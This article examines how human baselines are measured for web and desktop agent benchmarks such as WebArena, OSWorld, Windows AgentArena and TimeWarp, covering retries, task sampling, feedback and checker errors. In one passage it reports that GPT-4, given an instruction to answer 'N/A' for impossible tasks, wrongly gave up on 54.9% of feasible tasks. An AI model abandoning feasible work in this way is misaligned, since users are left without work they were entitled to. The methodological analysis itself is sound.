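# Human baselines for web and computer-use agent benchmarks: retries, task selection and correctness feedback

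## What is a human baseline on an interactive benchmark, and what is it for?

A human baseline is a measure of how well people do on a benchmark, such as their success rate, used as a reference for the scores of AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. In an interactive benchmark, the problems are tasks in working software. A person or an AI agent receives an instruction, tries to carry it out on a website or desktop computer, and passes or fails according to the result. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that reads pages or screens and issues clicks and keystrokes.

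*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is one such benchmark. It has 812 task instructions for working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store's administration pages. The copies run on the researchers' own machines because live websites change without notice and block automated visitors, either of which would make comparisons between systems unreliable.

Papers that introduce these benchmarks usually report one human score, as a percentage, beside the agents' scores. That score depends on how many tries people had, which tasks they tried again, whether the website looked the same the second time, and whether anyone told them an answer was wrong.

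### One order in a simulated shop

One task in *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) is to find a small, black, portable player for mini vinyl records and order it if possible. The shop is a simulation adapted from *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which has about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. A participant types a query, scans the results, opens a product page, may read further details, picks an option such as a colour, and buys. The shop then shows a confirmation code, and the participant reports it. The correct answer for this task is 59EC38CAE8.

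The instruction and its correct outcome make up the *goal*, which stays the same however the shop looks. Ishmam and Marino built the shop in six *versions*, most of them modelled on web design from a period between 2000 and 2025. The three oldest put product details on separate pages. The next two put them in tabs on the product page, and the 2025 version adds pop-up advertisements. A *task* is a goal paired with one version, so ordering the record player in the 2005 shop and ordering it in the 2025 shop are two tasks with one goal. With 231 goals and six versions, the benchmark has 1,386 tasks. In a benchmark with only one version of each site, such as WebArena, each goal corresponds to exactly one task.

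An *attempt* is one try at a task, from the opening page to the final answer. A *retry* is a later attempt by the same person at the same goal, on the same version of the task or a different one.

The *checker* is the program or judge that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here it compares the reported code with the stored one. This is enough because the shop computes the code from the product and the chosen option, so buying the same player in another colour would produce a different code and the attempt would fail. Any series of clicks that ends in the right purchase passes. Other goals need a checker that looks at the site itself. When the instruction is to post a question about New York, Zhou and colleagues' program finds the newest forum post and tests whether it is in the right section and contains the right words. A few goals cannot be checked mechanically, and Ishmam and Marino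 use a language model to judge two of their 231.

*Correctness feedback* is information from the experimenter about whether an attempt succeeded. A participant who is told "wrong product" before trying again knows what to correct, which a participant given no feedback may not.

### Three questions behind one percentage

A reader may take a human score as showing whether the task can be solved at all, how often a person succeeds at first sight, or how often a practised person succeeds. The answers to these questions can differ widely.

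Suppose three people each try four goals in one version of the shop, then try all four again, without being told how they did. The goals below come from Ishmam and Marino, but the results are invented.

| Goal | Correct on first attempt | Correct on second attempt | Solved at least once by someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the record player | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Order jeans with at least 60% cotton | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
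| Count the sound bars under 150 dollars | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Name the colour of a camera adapter | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Total | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The first-attempt success rate is 50%, and the same people reach 75% after some practice. The any-success rate, meaning the share of tasks that someone solved at least once, is 100%. All three figures are accurate for the same people on the same afternoon, but an agent that scores 60% beats only the first.

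Unlike the other questions, solvability can be settled by a single success, but not by any number of failures. Some successes need checking, since a person might guess "white" for the camera adapter without finding the picture, but is very unlikely to guess a ten-character order code. Because failed tasks may still be possible, a success rate is not a count of possible tasks, though it is sometimes read as one. *WebATLAS* (2025), which presents a web agent, states that many WebArena tasks cannot be performed, and gives as its reason that people completed only 78% of them.

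In half of the failures that Zhou and colleagues examined in recordings, participants had misread the instruction (for instance, reporting a travel distance when the question was about travel time), given part of the answer or stopped partway. These mistakes do not show that the tasks were impossible. The other failures were further off target, which does not settle whether those tasks could be completed either. WebArena may well contain broken tasks, but we cannot tell how many from the 78% human success rate.

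It also contains deliberately impossible instructions, such as a request for a shop's phone number when the site does not list one. The correct response is to report that the task cannot be done, and the human participants got all of these tasks right. "Solvable" must therefore mean that there is a response the checker accepts.

The simulated shop is a cleaner case because workers wrote each instruction from an actual product on sale, so a purchase that earns full marks always exists. Yet Yao and colleagues report a success rate of 50% for their average worker and 59.6% for the best seven of the thirteen they had trained. They also ran a program with access to the hidden scoring rule. It took the last search each expert had typed, tried every product and option in the results, and reached 87.8%. Most of the right purchases could be reached from the experts' own searches, but the experts missed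 many of them.

"Practised" is also ambiguous, because a person can be practised at one goal, one website, or a whole kind of software. For *OSWORLD*, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop system, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. Their result measures how well people do at first sight, and a professional who edits spreadsheets all day might do much better.

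*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, calls for them to report what people scored, how those scores were measured, and whether the people were average or expert. Benchmarks often report less than that, even when they involve no interaction. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that mostly test AI models with questions about images, and found a human baseline in 49 of them and a stated time limit in one.

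### What researchers do with the figure

One use of a human baseline is to show that the tasks are feasible. *OS-Marathon* (2026) sets long, repetitive computer tasks, on which the best agent succeeded 11.53% of the time and people 82.62%. It concludes that the gap comes from the agents' limits and not from impossible tasks. This is sound for the tasks that people finished, but the baseline doesn't show whether the remaining sixth or so are possible. Benchmark authors often check feasibility separately, before any baseline exists. Ishmam and Marino had annotators work through the sites to confirm that each goal could be done, and Xie and colleagues had two authors attempt every task that they had not annotated themselves.

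The human baseline also measures the gap between agents and people. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that people completed 72.36% of tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. With a gap that large, agents are behind people whichever of the three questions the baseline is used to answer.

The details of a human baseline matter when it is used to claim that an agent has reached human level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports a score of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%", and The Next Web (2026) repeated the comparison. By July the best agents had passed 85%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). The 72.4% matches, after rounding, what the students in the original study scored on software that was new to them. GPT-5.4 therefore beat newcomers by less than three points, and later agents beat them by a wide margin. This baseline can't be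 used to compare agents with people who know the programs.

Ishmam and Marino use their human baseline as a control, which is less common. They argue that because people did equally well on all six versions, the differences in agents' scores between versions cannot come from some versions making the goals harder.

A human baseline can measure the steps or time people take, as well as their success rate. *ComponentBench* (2026) counts steps and reports that an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of the tasks, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person took, even though each of the agent's steps could combine up to four actions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses human completion time as a proxy for difficulty, but reports that 44.4% of the workflows that take people under half an hour are hard for agents.

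An agent and people can also have similar success rates but succeed on different tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that, of 84 tasks in text-based terminal programs, there were five that the agent mostly completed and people mostly did not, and six where the reverse was true.

### Why interaction makes measurement harder

On a working website, unlike in a written test, one participant's actions can change the task for the next. For example, one instruction from Zhou and colleagues is to delete the reviews left by a scammer. Once a participant has done so, the next one has nothing to delete, and a checker that tested only for the absence of those reviews would pass someone who did nothing. Actions in one task can also change the correct answer to another. A different instruction asks when the user last bought shampoo, and the answer changes if an earlier participant has ordered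 some.

Researchers therefore reset the software between attempts. Zhou and colleagues supply scripts that return each site to a fixed initial state, and Xie and colleagues restore a snapshot, which is a stored copy of a virtual computer's complete state. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop and mobile systems, recommends starting people from the same state as the agents, scoring both with the same checker, and excluding crashes and failed restores from the comparison. Otherwise, differences in set-up may account for part of the gap between human and agent scores.

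Human participants cannot be reset between attempts, so they carry over what they learn about a site. Someone who has ordered twenty products knows where the search box is and what sort of query finds the right item. This knowledge helps because the search box can be hard to find. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia site that Ishmam and Marino built, it is at the bottom of the page, and in a recent version of their news site it appears only after a click on an icon. A participant's first attempt at a goal may well be their fiftieth visit to the site, so "first sight" describes the goal better than the site. The agents in the same study work only from the record of the current attempt, whereas the participants tried every goal once on one version and then retried some of the goals on all six, with whatever they had learned from earlier attempts.

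Unlike a paper test, a website also responds to what participants do. An empty results page suggests that the query was poor. A confirmation page shows that an order went through, but not that it was the right one, because the shop issues a code for every purchase and participants can't tell from the code whether they bought the correct record player. The original shop also displayed the score on the page, which amounts to correctness feedback, and Ishmam and Marino removed it. Withholding the results still leaves the site's ordinary signals in place, and how much they help varies from goal to goal. Someone buying a record player learns that the purchase went through, while someone counting sound bars under 150 dollars gets no confirmation of any kind.

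## How have web and computer-use benchmarks measured human success in one attempt?

Most published human baselines for web and desktop agents are first-attempt success rates. Zhou and colleagues measured one for WebArena, and Xie and colleagues measured one for OSWorld. In *Windows AgentArena*, Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured one for Windows, adapting about two thirds of their tasks from OSWorld. In *WebDS*, Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026) gave people data-analysis problems that begin on public websites.

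| Benchmark | People | Tasks | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 5 computer science graduate students | 170 | Not stated | 78.24% |
| OSWorld | Computer science students, number not stated | 369 | Not stated | 72.36% |
| WebArena, retested by OSWorld's authors | Same set-up as for OSWorld | 100 | Not stated | 88% |
| Windows AgentArena | 1 casual Windows user | 154 | Not stated | 74.5% |
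| WebDS | 6 people with data-science experience | Not stated | 30 minutes | 90% |

The original human success rates for WebArena, OSWorld and Windows AgentArena are within six percentage points of one another. But one of them is based on a single person, and the two rates for WebArena differ by almost ten points.

### WebArena: one task per template

WebArena's 812 instructions come from 241 templates, which are sentences with gaps to fill. For example, one template asks the user to fork a code project (make a personal copy of it), and filling in a different project name creates a different task. Zhou and colleagues took one task from each of 170 templates and gave these tasks to five students, who spent an average of 110 seconds on each.

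The students passed 74.68% of the tasks that asked for information (59 of 79) and 81.32% of the others (74 of 91), for a total of 133 of 170. Each task therefore seems to have counted once, based on one student's attempt. If the students shared the work evenly, each did 34 tasks. They were right on every deliberately impossible task, but the published percentages only work out if the sample contained just seven of them.

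Some later papers give the sample size as 179. For instance, *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) tested a web agent on a "179-task" human subset. The number comes from the resources page of WebArena (2023), which has recordings of people attempting 179 tasks and repeats the 78.24% figure. A news item on WebArena's main page says the same recordings cover "~170 tasks".

The published rate of 78.24% was probably calculated from 170 tasks, not 179. With 179 tasks and one attempt each, 140 successes would give 78.21% and 141 would give 78.77%, so 78.24% is not a possible score. It is unclear why there are nine more recordings than scored tasks, but including them would not change the rate much. It would fall to about 74% if all nine were failures and rise to about 79% if all nine were successes.

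The participants read guidelines largely identical to the agents' prompt, which describes the browser, lists rules and includes an instruction to answer "N/A" if a task seems impossible. That instruction had a large effect on agents, with GPT-4 wrongly giving up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks when it was included. Zhou and colleagues did not test people without it, so its effect on the human score is unknown.

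WebArena's 78.24% human success rate comes from people with technical training, and the paper acknowledges that others might score differently. It notes that an average user may not know what a git merge request is (a proposal to add changes to a shared code project) or how to create a product in a shop's administration system. The paper gives no time limit and does not mention practice on the sites or feedback on results.

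### OSWorld: all 369 tasks, on unfamiliar software

Xie and colleagues collected a human attempt at every task in the benchmark, so the success rate does not depend on a choice of sample. People succeeded on 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%). The median time was 111.94 seconds, but a significant number of tasks took 900 seconds or more.

The human success rate varied little across types of software, from 70.51% for everyday programs such as the browser and mail client to 75.00% for operations on the system itself. Agents of the time were far less consistent across types, and the best of them passed 26.53% of tasks in professional software and 3.58% in office programs. Xie and colleagues suggest that people may understand and carry out tasks differently from the models. Pooling the students' results may also have evened out the human rates, because one student's ignorance of spreadsheets matters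 less when other students did some of the spreadsheet tasks. The paper does not state how many students there were or which tasks each one did.

Xie's team kept repairing faulty tasks while the human tests and agent runs were under way, and spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. The description of the study also leaves unclear how human results were handled when a task was repaired. If failures on a faulty version stayed in the count, 72.36% understates human success on the final benchmark. If students tried a task again after its repair, the figure is not purely a first-attempt rate.

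### Windows AgentArena: one person in five sittings

Bonatti and colleagues describe their procedure more fully than either of the earlier teams, but they tested only one person, a casual Windows user. The user took the tasks in random order, first deciding whether each was possible and then trying it without help from other people or the internet. The work took about an hour and a half over five sittings. If that is the total, the user averaged roughly 35 seconds per task.

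The researchers did not tell the participant the running success rate, but they did reveal individual failures. Whenever the participant failed a task, the researchers demonstrated a correct method and had the participant repeat the task to count the steps it required. The task still counted as a failure, so 74.5% is the success rate for first attempts at each task.

The demonstrations could have helped with later tasks, though. One task is to set the VLC media player to save recordings to the Desktop, and another is to set it to save them to the Downloads folder. Several browser settings appear twice, once for Chrome and once for Edge. Someone who failed the first task in such a pair and then watched the solution would have had a good chance of completing the second.

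With a single participant, gaps in that person's knowledge also directly affect the baseline. The participant passed 91.7% of the tasks in small utilities such as Clock and Paint, but only 42.8% of the 21 tasks in VLC. Without VLC, the overall rate would have been just under 80%. A regular VLC user might well have scored about that, and someone who had never opened a spreadsheet might have scored far lower. The results on the 154 tasks are reasonable evidence of how this person uses Windows, but they provide almost no information about how much casual users differ.

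### Two results for the same benchmark

To find out whether desktop tasks are harder for people than web tasks, Xie and colleagues also tested people on 100 WebArena tasks "under the same evaluation setup" as their own. People succeeded on 88% of these tasks, compared with the 78.24% that Zhou and colleagues had found.

One tired or careless participant could account for most of the gap between the two rates. If four of Zhou's five students had passed 85% of their share and the fifth had passed half, the average would have been 78%. Neither paper gives results for each person. The attempts were not independent, because each student did many tasks. If they had been, each rate would have a margin of error of about six points, and a gap this wide would occur by chance three or four times in a hundred.

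Zhou's participants were graduate students in computer science, and Xie's were college students in the same subject. There is no obvious difference between the groups that would favour Xie's. If anything, one would expect the graduate students to do better.

The choice of tasks may have affected the measured success rates. Zhou and colleagues took one task per template, which gave each template in their sample equal weight. Xie and colleagues do not state how they chose their 100 tasks. A random draw from all 812 tasks would favour templates with many tasks, and those could be easier. Difficulty also varies within a template. Forking one named project is simple, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but forking every project that belongs to Facebook takes many repetitions.

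The mix of task types in Xie's sample cannot by itself explain the 88% success rate. Zhou's students did better on tasks that did not ask for information, but their rate on those tasks suggests a result of about 81% even if all 100 of Xie's tasks had been of that sort. For task selection to explain the difference, Xie's sample would have to contain easier tasks within each category, and nobody can check that without a list of the 100 tasks.

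Different instructions could also explain the gap between the two studies, which is about 17 tasks in 170. Zhou's students had the agents' guidelines, while Xie and colleagues do not print the instructions their participants received. Half of the 37 failures among Zhou's students, or about 18, were misread instructions, incomplete answers or unfinished actions. Without those failures, the students would have scored about 89%. A clearer reminder to answer the whole question could therefore, in principle, close the gap. So could more careful participants or a checker that accepted partial answers, so this calculation does not show which of these is the cause.

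WebArena's checker may well grade some answers incorrectly. It grades some answers by exact match and others by whether they contain certain words. It uses GPT-4 for the rest, and an answer that GPT-4 grades as partially correct gets no credit. Zhou and colleagues graded 40 examples themselves, and their grades matched GPT-4's on 39.

Oyamada and colleagues later found that the automatic scorer passed some wrong results and failed some right ones on a "non-trivial fraction" of tasks, so three annotators checked every judgment by hand. ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified*, a revised release, dropped both the language-model judge and word-fragment matching. The answer key also changed in October 2023, when the WebArena team re-examined the whole dataset and fixed the annotation errors they spotted, according to the project notes on WebArena's package page.

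A checker can fail a correct attempt because of an error in the answer key, or pass an incorrect one because its matching is too loose. Xie and colleagues say they recorded whether each attempt was correct, but they do not say whether a program or a person judged it, or which release of WebArena they used. The checker's effect is probably the easiest to isolate, because the first study's recordings are public and someone could score them again.

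Zhou and colleagues report a mean of 110 seconds and Xie and colleagues a median of 35.38 seconds for their WebArena tasks. A few very long attempts can raise a mean while barely changing a median, so these figures do not show whether the people in the second study were much faster or only slightly faster.

The papers rule out a different mix of task categories as the explanation, but we can't separate the effects of the participants, the difficulty of the particular tasks, the instructions and the checker, because all four may have changed at once.

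Which WebArena figure to use depends on the comparison. *OS-Omni* cites OSWorld's 72.36% and WebArena's 88% as evidence that desktop tasks are harder than web tasks. These are the right figures to compare because both come from the same researchers, who say they used the same set-up. Using Zhou's figure for WebArena instead would shrink the difference to six points, which could easily be chance. The choice is harder when comparing an agent with people on WebArena, because the 80.4% that Oyamada and colleagues report for their agent is above Zhou's human rate but below the 88%.

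Xie's participants completed 88 of the 100 WebArena tasks they tried. If that sample is typical and the scoring is sound, the share of impossible tasks is probably closer to a tenth than a fifth, and may be much smaller. *WebATLAS*, however, took the 78% figure as evidence that many of the tasks are impossible.

### Longer tasks and fewer success rates

The 170 tasks in the WebArena study took about five hours in total, at 110 seconds a task, and five people shared the work. Tasks in newer benchmarks take much longer, and researchers have responded in different ways.

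Hsu and colleagues kept success rate as the measure and set a limit of 30 minutes per task. Their six participants had the same browser, websites and tools as the agents. Each participant did one warm-up task first, which matters because someone new to the interface may fail the first task out of confusion about how it works. Each then worked on one of two separate random sets of tasks, starting from the same web address as the agents.

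The paper does not define the "±3%" margin on the resulting 90%. A standard error of that size would imply about 100 attempts in total, while a conventional 95% interval would imply nearly 400. The margin might also describe the spread between participants or between the two sets of tasks. The description of the study omits the size of each set, whether participants learned their results, and how many ran out of time.

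Hsu and colleagues used only WebDS tasks that had a reference answer, so the 90% does not cover the benchmark's open-ended tasks, such as writing a report for a university committee.

Even when there is a reference answer, a language model decides whether the response matches it. In a separate check on 400 agent attempts, the model's verdicts agreed with those of human raters 93% of the time. With 7% disagreement, the model can measure a failure rate of 10% only roughly, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

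*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks. Annotators estimated that a skilled person would need a median of about 1.6 hours per task, and more than an hour for 69.6% of them. One task is to file an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails, including an email that arrives halfway through. The main results list only agents and give no human success rate.

During quality control, two annotators worked through each task from beginning to end, and the team revised or removed tasks that were infeasible or ambiguous. This is good evidence that the remaining tasks can be done, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate. A task the annotators couldn't complete would have been revised or removed, whereas an ordinary human study would have counted it as a failure.

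*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, states that it has no controlled human baseline. Its tasks end in a finished document or spreadsheet. The paper estimates that a task takes three hours on average, based on the edit history of its own reference answers, which Google Drive records at intervals of about three minutes. At that average, paying one person per task 15 dollars an hour would cost 4,950 dollars for all 110 tasks, before fees.

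That is a real expense for a university group, but it is small compared with the cost of running agents. The best configuration in *OSWorld 2.0* cost about 72 dollars a task, or roughly 7,800 dollars for one pass through the benchmark. Skilled people would charge more than 15 dollars an hour, and finding participants who know music notation software or computer-aided design may be harder than paying them.

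*OS-Omni* reports time instead of success. It gives a mean of 200.97 seconds for its own tasks and calls this 1.80 times OSWorld's median of 111.94 seconds. Many of OSWorld's tasks took 900 seconds or more, so its mean must be well above its median, and using the same kind of average for both would probably give a smaller ratio.

The time people take does not depend only on the number of actions either. In the same study, people needed the fewest steps on Android (45.63 on average) and the most on macOS (89.43), yet they finished sooner on macOS than on Android. Waiting for programs to open and checking that a file had saved properly also take time.

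### How much do benchmark papers usually report?

Among these sources, only the *HumanVQA* audit systematically counts what papers report about their human baselines. It covers benchmarks in which participants answer questions about pictures, not ones in which they operate websites. Of the 49 papers with a human baseline, 28 do not report how many people the score is based on. Only one gives the screen resolution, and only one gives a time limit.

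The studies of web and desktop tasks do somewhat better at reporting the number of participants, which Zhou, Bonatti and Hsu all give. They do hardly better on time limits, which only Hsu and colleagues state. Four teams are too few for a survey, and these benchmarks are among the more prominent ones. The *HumanVQA* researchers also fairly note that the missing details they counted show poor documentation and not necessarily a poor study.

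They then measured how much such details can matter. People answered questions about 960 images, either after an 80-millisecond glimpse or at their own pace, with the question shown before or after the image. Accuracy on the same items differed by 14 points between the easiest and hardest conditions, and by 24 points on one benchmark. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, and six beat people who saw the question first and took their time.

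The researchers also compared their results with three published human scores. One was within two points of their most favourable condition. The other two were 13 and 38 points higher than their best results, even though their own version offered only two answers. The 38-point gap was on a benchmark of small details in large images, where participants may have needed to zoom in and could not. These numbers can't be applied to websites, because a task like ordering a record player involves nothing like an 80-millisecond glimpse. But when a second team tested people on WebArena, they also scored below the published human figure, though by a smaller margin.

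## How does the two-stage protocol work, and what did it find?

The people who attempted WebArena and OSWorld tasks saw each website or program in only one version. TimeWarp has six versions of every site, and Ishmam and Marino wanted a human success rate for each. Having people carry out every goal six times would be slow and tedious, so they avoided most of that work by having people repeat only some of the goals. The resulting human success rate is 97.1% for every version. The best agent in their tests, a small open model they had trained on the same websites, reached 37.7%.

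### Six versions of three websites

Ishmam and Marino published TimeWarp in March 2026 and revised the paper in October. TimeWarp has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Its 231 goals fall into four groups. Wiki, News and Shop goals need one site each, and multi-site goals need more than one. A multi-site goal might start at the encyclopedia's article on probability, move to a product search in the shop, and end at the encyclopedia's article on the product's brand.

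Each site has six versions, five of which imitate real designs. The encyclopedia follows Wikipedia from 2001 onwards, the news site follows the BBC from about 1998, and the shop follows Amazon, except for a 2025 version modelled on the discount retailer Temu. The sixth version, which isn't tied to any period, is a plain layout for the encyclopedia and the news site, and the original WebShop interface for the shop. Ishmam and Marino worked from archived copies of the real sites. They could find only the main page of the 2001 Wikipedia, so they inferred the design of its article pages from that.

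The same goal can take more work in some versions than in others. One goal in *timewarp / test.csv*, the released file of test goals, is to find the difference in population between China's two special administrative regions, Hong Kong and Macau. In the plain version of the encyclopedia, a participant can find each region's article by typing a few letters into a box at the top of the page and picking from a list of suggestions. In the 2001 version, the box is at the bottom of the page and offers no suggestions, so the participant has to scroll down and type the exact title. The article also has no table of contents, so finding the population may take more scrolling.

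On the news site, a modern version based on the BBC's site of 2023 to 2025 adds a step to searching. One goal is to count the articles on Morocco published in 2009, of which there is one. In the older versions, the participant types "Morocco" into a search box, but in the modern version the box appears only after a click on an icon. Ishmam and Marino report that agents often make mistakes at this step. Most people have used such icons elsewhere and probably lose a second or two.

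The number of links, buttons and other controls on a page also varies by layout. The average shop page has about four in the original WebShop layout and 35 in the Temu version. On the news site, the average ranges from 19 to 63. The encyclopedia's average varies much less in proportion, from 329 to 398, because most of its controls are links within the articles.

### Stage one: every goal on one version

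In the first stage, participants try every goal once, on a version that Ishmam and Marino pick at random for that goal. For example, a participant might count articles on the 2008 version of the news site and then order jeans from the Temu version of the shop. Ishmam and Marino say this stage is meant to find out which goals people find easier.

Because the choice is random, no version gets the easy goals by design. But each version gets only about a sixth of the goals, too few for a useful comparison between versions. With about 100 goals, each version would get roughly 17, and one mistake would lower its success rate by six points.

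A single failure is also hard to interpret. Someone who gives the wrong population difference on the 2001 version of the encyclopedia may have looked up the wrong places or given up on finding the search box. Another attempt on the same version would not distinguish between these explanations very well, but attempts on the other five versions might.

### Stage two: some goals on all six versions

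The retry set includes every goal that participants got wrong in stage one, plus the solved goals that Ishmam and Marino consider more challenging. Participants attempt each goal in the set on all six versions, including the one they have already used.

Nobody tells participants whether their earlier attempt was right. The goals they repeat include both failed and solved ones, so a request to repeat a goal does not reveal the result either.

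Suppose a participant orders the wrong jeans in the 2005 version of the shop. That goal goes into the retry set, and the participant attempts it six more times, once in each version. If they fail only in the 2005 version, something about that version is probably causing the failure. If they buy the wrong jeans all six times, they have more likely misunderstood the instruction. Participants don't retry a goal they solved in stage one unless Ishmam and Marino consider it challenging.

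The final success rate is "based on the results from these two stages", but Ishmam and Marino do not explain how they combine the results. In the example, they could give the jeans goal a separate result for each version, count it as solved in every version because the participant solved it in at least one, or average all seven attempts.

### How much work this saves

The two-stage protocol takes *n* + 6*r* attempts per participant, where *n* is the number of goals and *r* is the number of goals in the retry set. Six full passes take 6*n* attempts, so the two-stage protocol takes fewer attempts when the retry set contains less than five sixths of the goals.

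For 103 goals, which is probably the number behind the published rates, six full passes would take 618 attempts. A retry set of 20 goals would reduce that to 223. At 110 seconds per attempt, the average in the WebArena study, each participant would need just under seven hours instead of nearly nineteen. Participants would also not have to do easy goals six times, by which point many would be repeating an answer they remembered.

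Because of this saving, the protocol gives less information about the goals outside the retry set. Suppose people can work out the population difference on every version of the encyclopedia except the oldest. Stage one has a five in six chance of using one of the other versions, where they succeed. Nobody then tries the goal on the oldest version unless Ishmam and Marino add it to the retry set because they think it is challenging.

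The protocol is therefore good at finding goals that are hard in every version, because people are likely to fail them in stage one whichever version they get. It is much worse at finding goals that are hard in only one version, and those goals matter most for a benchmark about changes in web design.

### A reconstruction: 100 of 103 goals

Ishmam and Marino report the human results only as percentages: 100% on Wiki goals, 95.4% on News, 96.3% on Shop and 95.6% on multi-site goals. They do not state how many goals these percentages cover. The likely number given below is reconstructed from other figures in the paper and is not a result they published.

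The 231 goals are divided into a training set and a test set. To collect training examples, Ishmam and Marino ran a GPT-5 agent on the training goals in all six versions, and it succeeded in 757 of 768 attempts. Dividing 768 by six gives 128 training goals, which leaves 103 for testing.

The scores of the other agents support the figure of 103 goals. In one experiment on a single version, each score is an average over three runs. The Wiki scores include 16.1%, 17.2%, 18.3% and 19.4%, which correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 18 successes in 93 attempts, or three runs of 31 goals. Similarly, the News scores fit 22 goals, the Shop scores 27 and the multi-site scores 23, which brings the total to 103.

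With the number of goals in each group, the human percentages can be turned back into counts.

| Group | Test goals | Goals solved | Calculated rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 31 | 31 | 100% | 100% |
| News | 22 | 21 | 95.45% | 95.4% |
| Shop | 27 | 26 | 96.30% | 96.3% |
| Multi-site | 23 | 22 | 95.65% | 95.6% |
| All | 103 | 100 | 97.09% | 97.1% |

The published News and multi-site rates are a tenth of a point lower than normal rounding would give. Each rate is still close to only one whole number of solved goals, because one more failure in either group would lower its rate by more than four points.

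The 97.1% human rate probably does not cover all 231 goals. If each goal counted once, as solved or failed, 224 successes would give 97.0% and 225 would give 97.4%, with no possible score in between. Yet Ishmam and Marino write that participants attempted "all tasks in the dataset", by which they may have meant the test set. Alternatively, participants may have attempted all 231 goals, and the published rate may cover only the test goals, as the agents' rates do. In that case, participants would also have practised on 128 training goals of similar kinds on the same sites.

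The counts in the table are for the simplest case, where each goal has one overall result. Several participants with the same average would produce the same percentages.

Differences between the four groups mean very little, because one failed goal separates a perfect score from 95.4%. The 100% on Wiki goals is still impressive, given how laborious some of them are. One requires listing every animal named in particular sections of the articles on New Zealand and Australia. The stored answer in *timewarp / test.csv* lists 18 animals, with a note that one or two may be missing. People probably didn't get every goal of this kind right on the first try, so the retries may well have contributed to the perfect score.

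### Why is the rate the same in every version?

A rate of 97.1% in each of the six versions means three failures per version, or 18 in total. If those failures fell at random, they would divide evenly only about once in 700 times. It is much more likely that the same three goals count as failures in every version.

Some of this consistency comes from the protocol itself. A goal that someone solved in stage one and never retried has a result on only one of the six versions. To publish a rate for each version, Ishmam and Marino must have either counted the goal as solved on the other five or left it out of those five rates. If they had left such goals out, each rate would cover a different selection of goals, and six different selections would be very unlikely to all give 97.1%. So they almost certainly counted these goals as solved on all six versions.

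The inferred results could easily outnumber the observed ones. If the retry set had 20 goals, people would have tried those 20 on all six versions and the other 83 on one version each, for a total of 203 tasks out of 618. The remaining 415 results, about two thirds of the total, would rest on the assumption that someone who solves a goal on one version can solve it on the others. That is probably true most of the time for easy goals, but the human baseline is supposed to test it.

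Only the retried goals could have produced a difference between versions, and two explanations for why they did not are plausible. People may have done equally well on every version, so that each retried goal was solved on all six or failed on all six. Or Ishmam and Marino may have counted a goal as solved on all six versions once someone had solved it on any of them. The published rate would then be an any-success rate, which would be the same for every version by construction.

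The first explanation requires people to have been very consistent. Suppose again that the retry set had 20 goals and that people failed three of them every time. They would then have had to succeed in all 102 attempts at the other 17. The chance of that is 36% if people get 99% of such attempts right, but only about 4% if they get 97% right. I would expect a few slips, because these were goals that people had already got wrong or that Ishmam and Marino had picked as challenging.

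That makes it more likely that one success counted for every version, but a small retry set and careful participants could have produced the same figures.

Another reason to suspect this rule is that Ishmam and Marino use a similar principle elsewhere in the paper. They argue that a goal that can be solved in one version should in principle be solvable in all of them. This is reasonable, since the articles and products are the same and only the route to them changes. But people may not succeed equally often in each version, because some routes can make mistakes more likely.

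The scoring rule matters because Ishmam and Marino use the equal human rates as evidence that no version is harder than another. But if one success counted for all versions, people could have failed every retried goal on the 2001 encyclopedia and the rates would still be equal, as long as they solved those goals on another version.

Two agents that work from screenshots with numbered labels on the page elements had almost the same overall success rate (11.9% and 11.0%), but the first varied by 18.8 points between versions and the second by 7.4. This is good evidence that some agents are more sensitive to design changes than others. But both agents did worst on the oldest version and best on the fourth, as one would expect if the oldest version were simply harder to use by eye. Ruling that out requires human results on each version.

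Ishmam and Marino already have a measure that would help, the *flip rate*, which tracks goals that an agent solves on at least one version but fails on at least one other. Training on all six versions reduced it from 0.753 to 0.638 for one of their agents, but they do not report it for people. A human flip rate of zero on the retried goals would mean that people were equally successful on every version, whereas a higher rate would mean that the combined score hides some failures.

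### The three failures

Ishmam and Marino do not identify the three goals that people failed. If they followed their protocol, each of these goals was in the retry set, and participants either got it wrong in stage one or had trouble with it later. A participant who failed a goal in stage one and then on all six versions would have failed seven times. A misunderstood instruction or a disagreement with the checker would explain seven failures in a row better than carelessness, since either would produce the same wrong result each time.

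The checker and the human reviewer sometimes disagreed. In the first release of the paper, GPT-5 judged every answer. Ishmam and Marino tested it on a goal to order fruit juice, a cocktail mix and pesto, and to report the confirmation codes. GPT-5 rejected the three correct codes because they were in a different order from the stored answer, although the instruction did not ask for any order. The human reviewer thought the answer should have passed.

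By October, Ishmam and Marino had replaced GPT-5 with fixed rules for all but two of the goals and corrected five stored answers. The overall human success rate is 97.1% in both releases, although a single changed verdict would move it by about one point. The corrections may have affected only training goals, they may not have changed whether people's answers counted as correct, or nobody may have scored the human answers again.

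### What Ishmam and Marino do not report

The paper describes the human baseline in a single paragraph in an appendix. Ishmam and Marino's project page for the benchmark covers the goals, the versions and the agents' results, but not the human participants or their retries.

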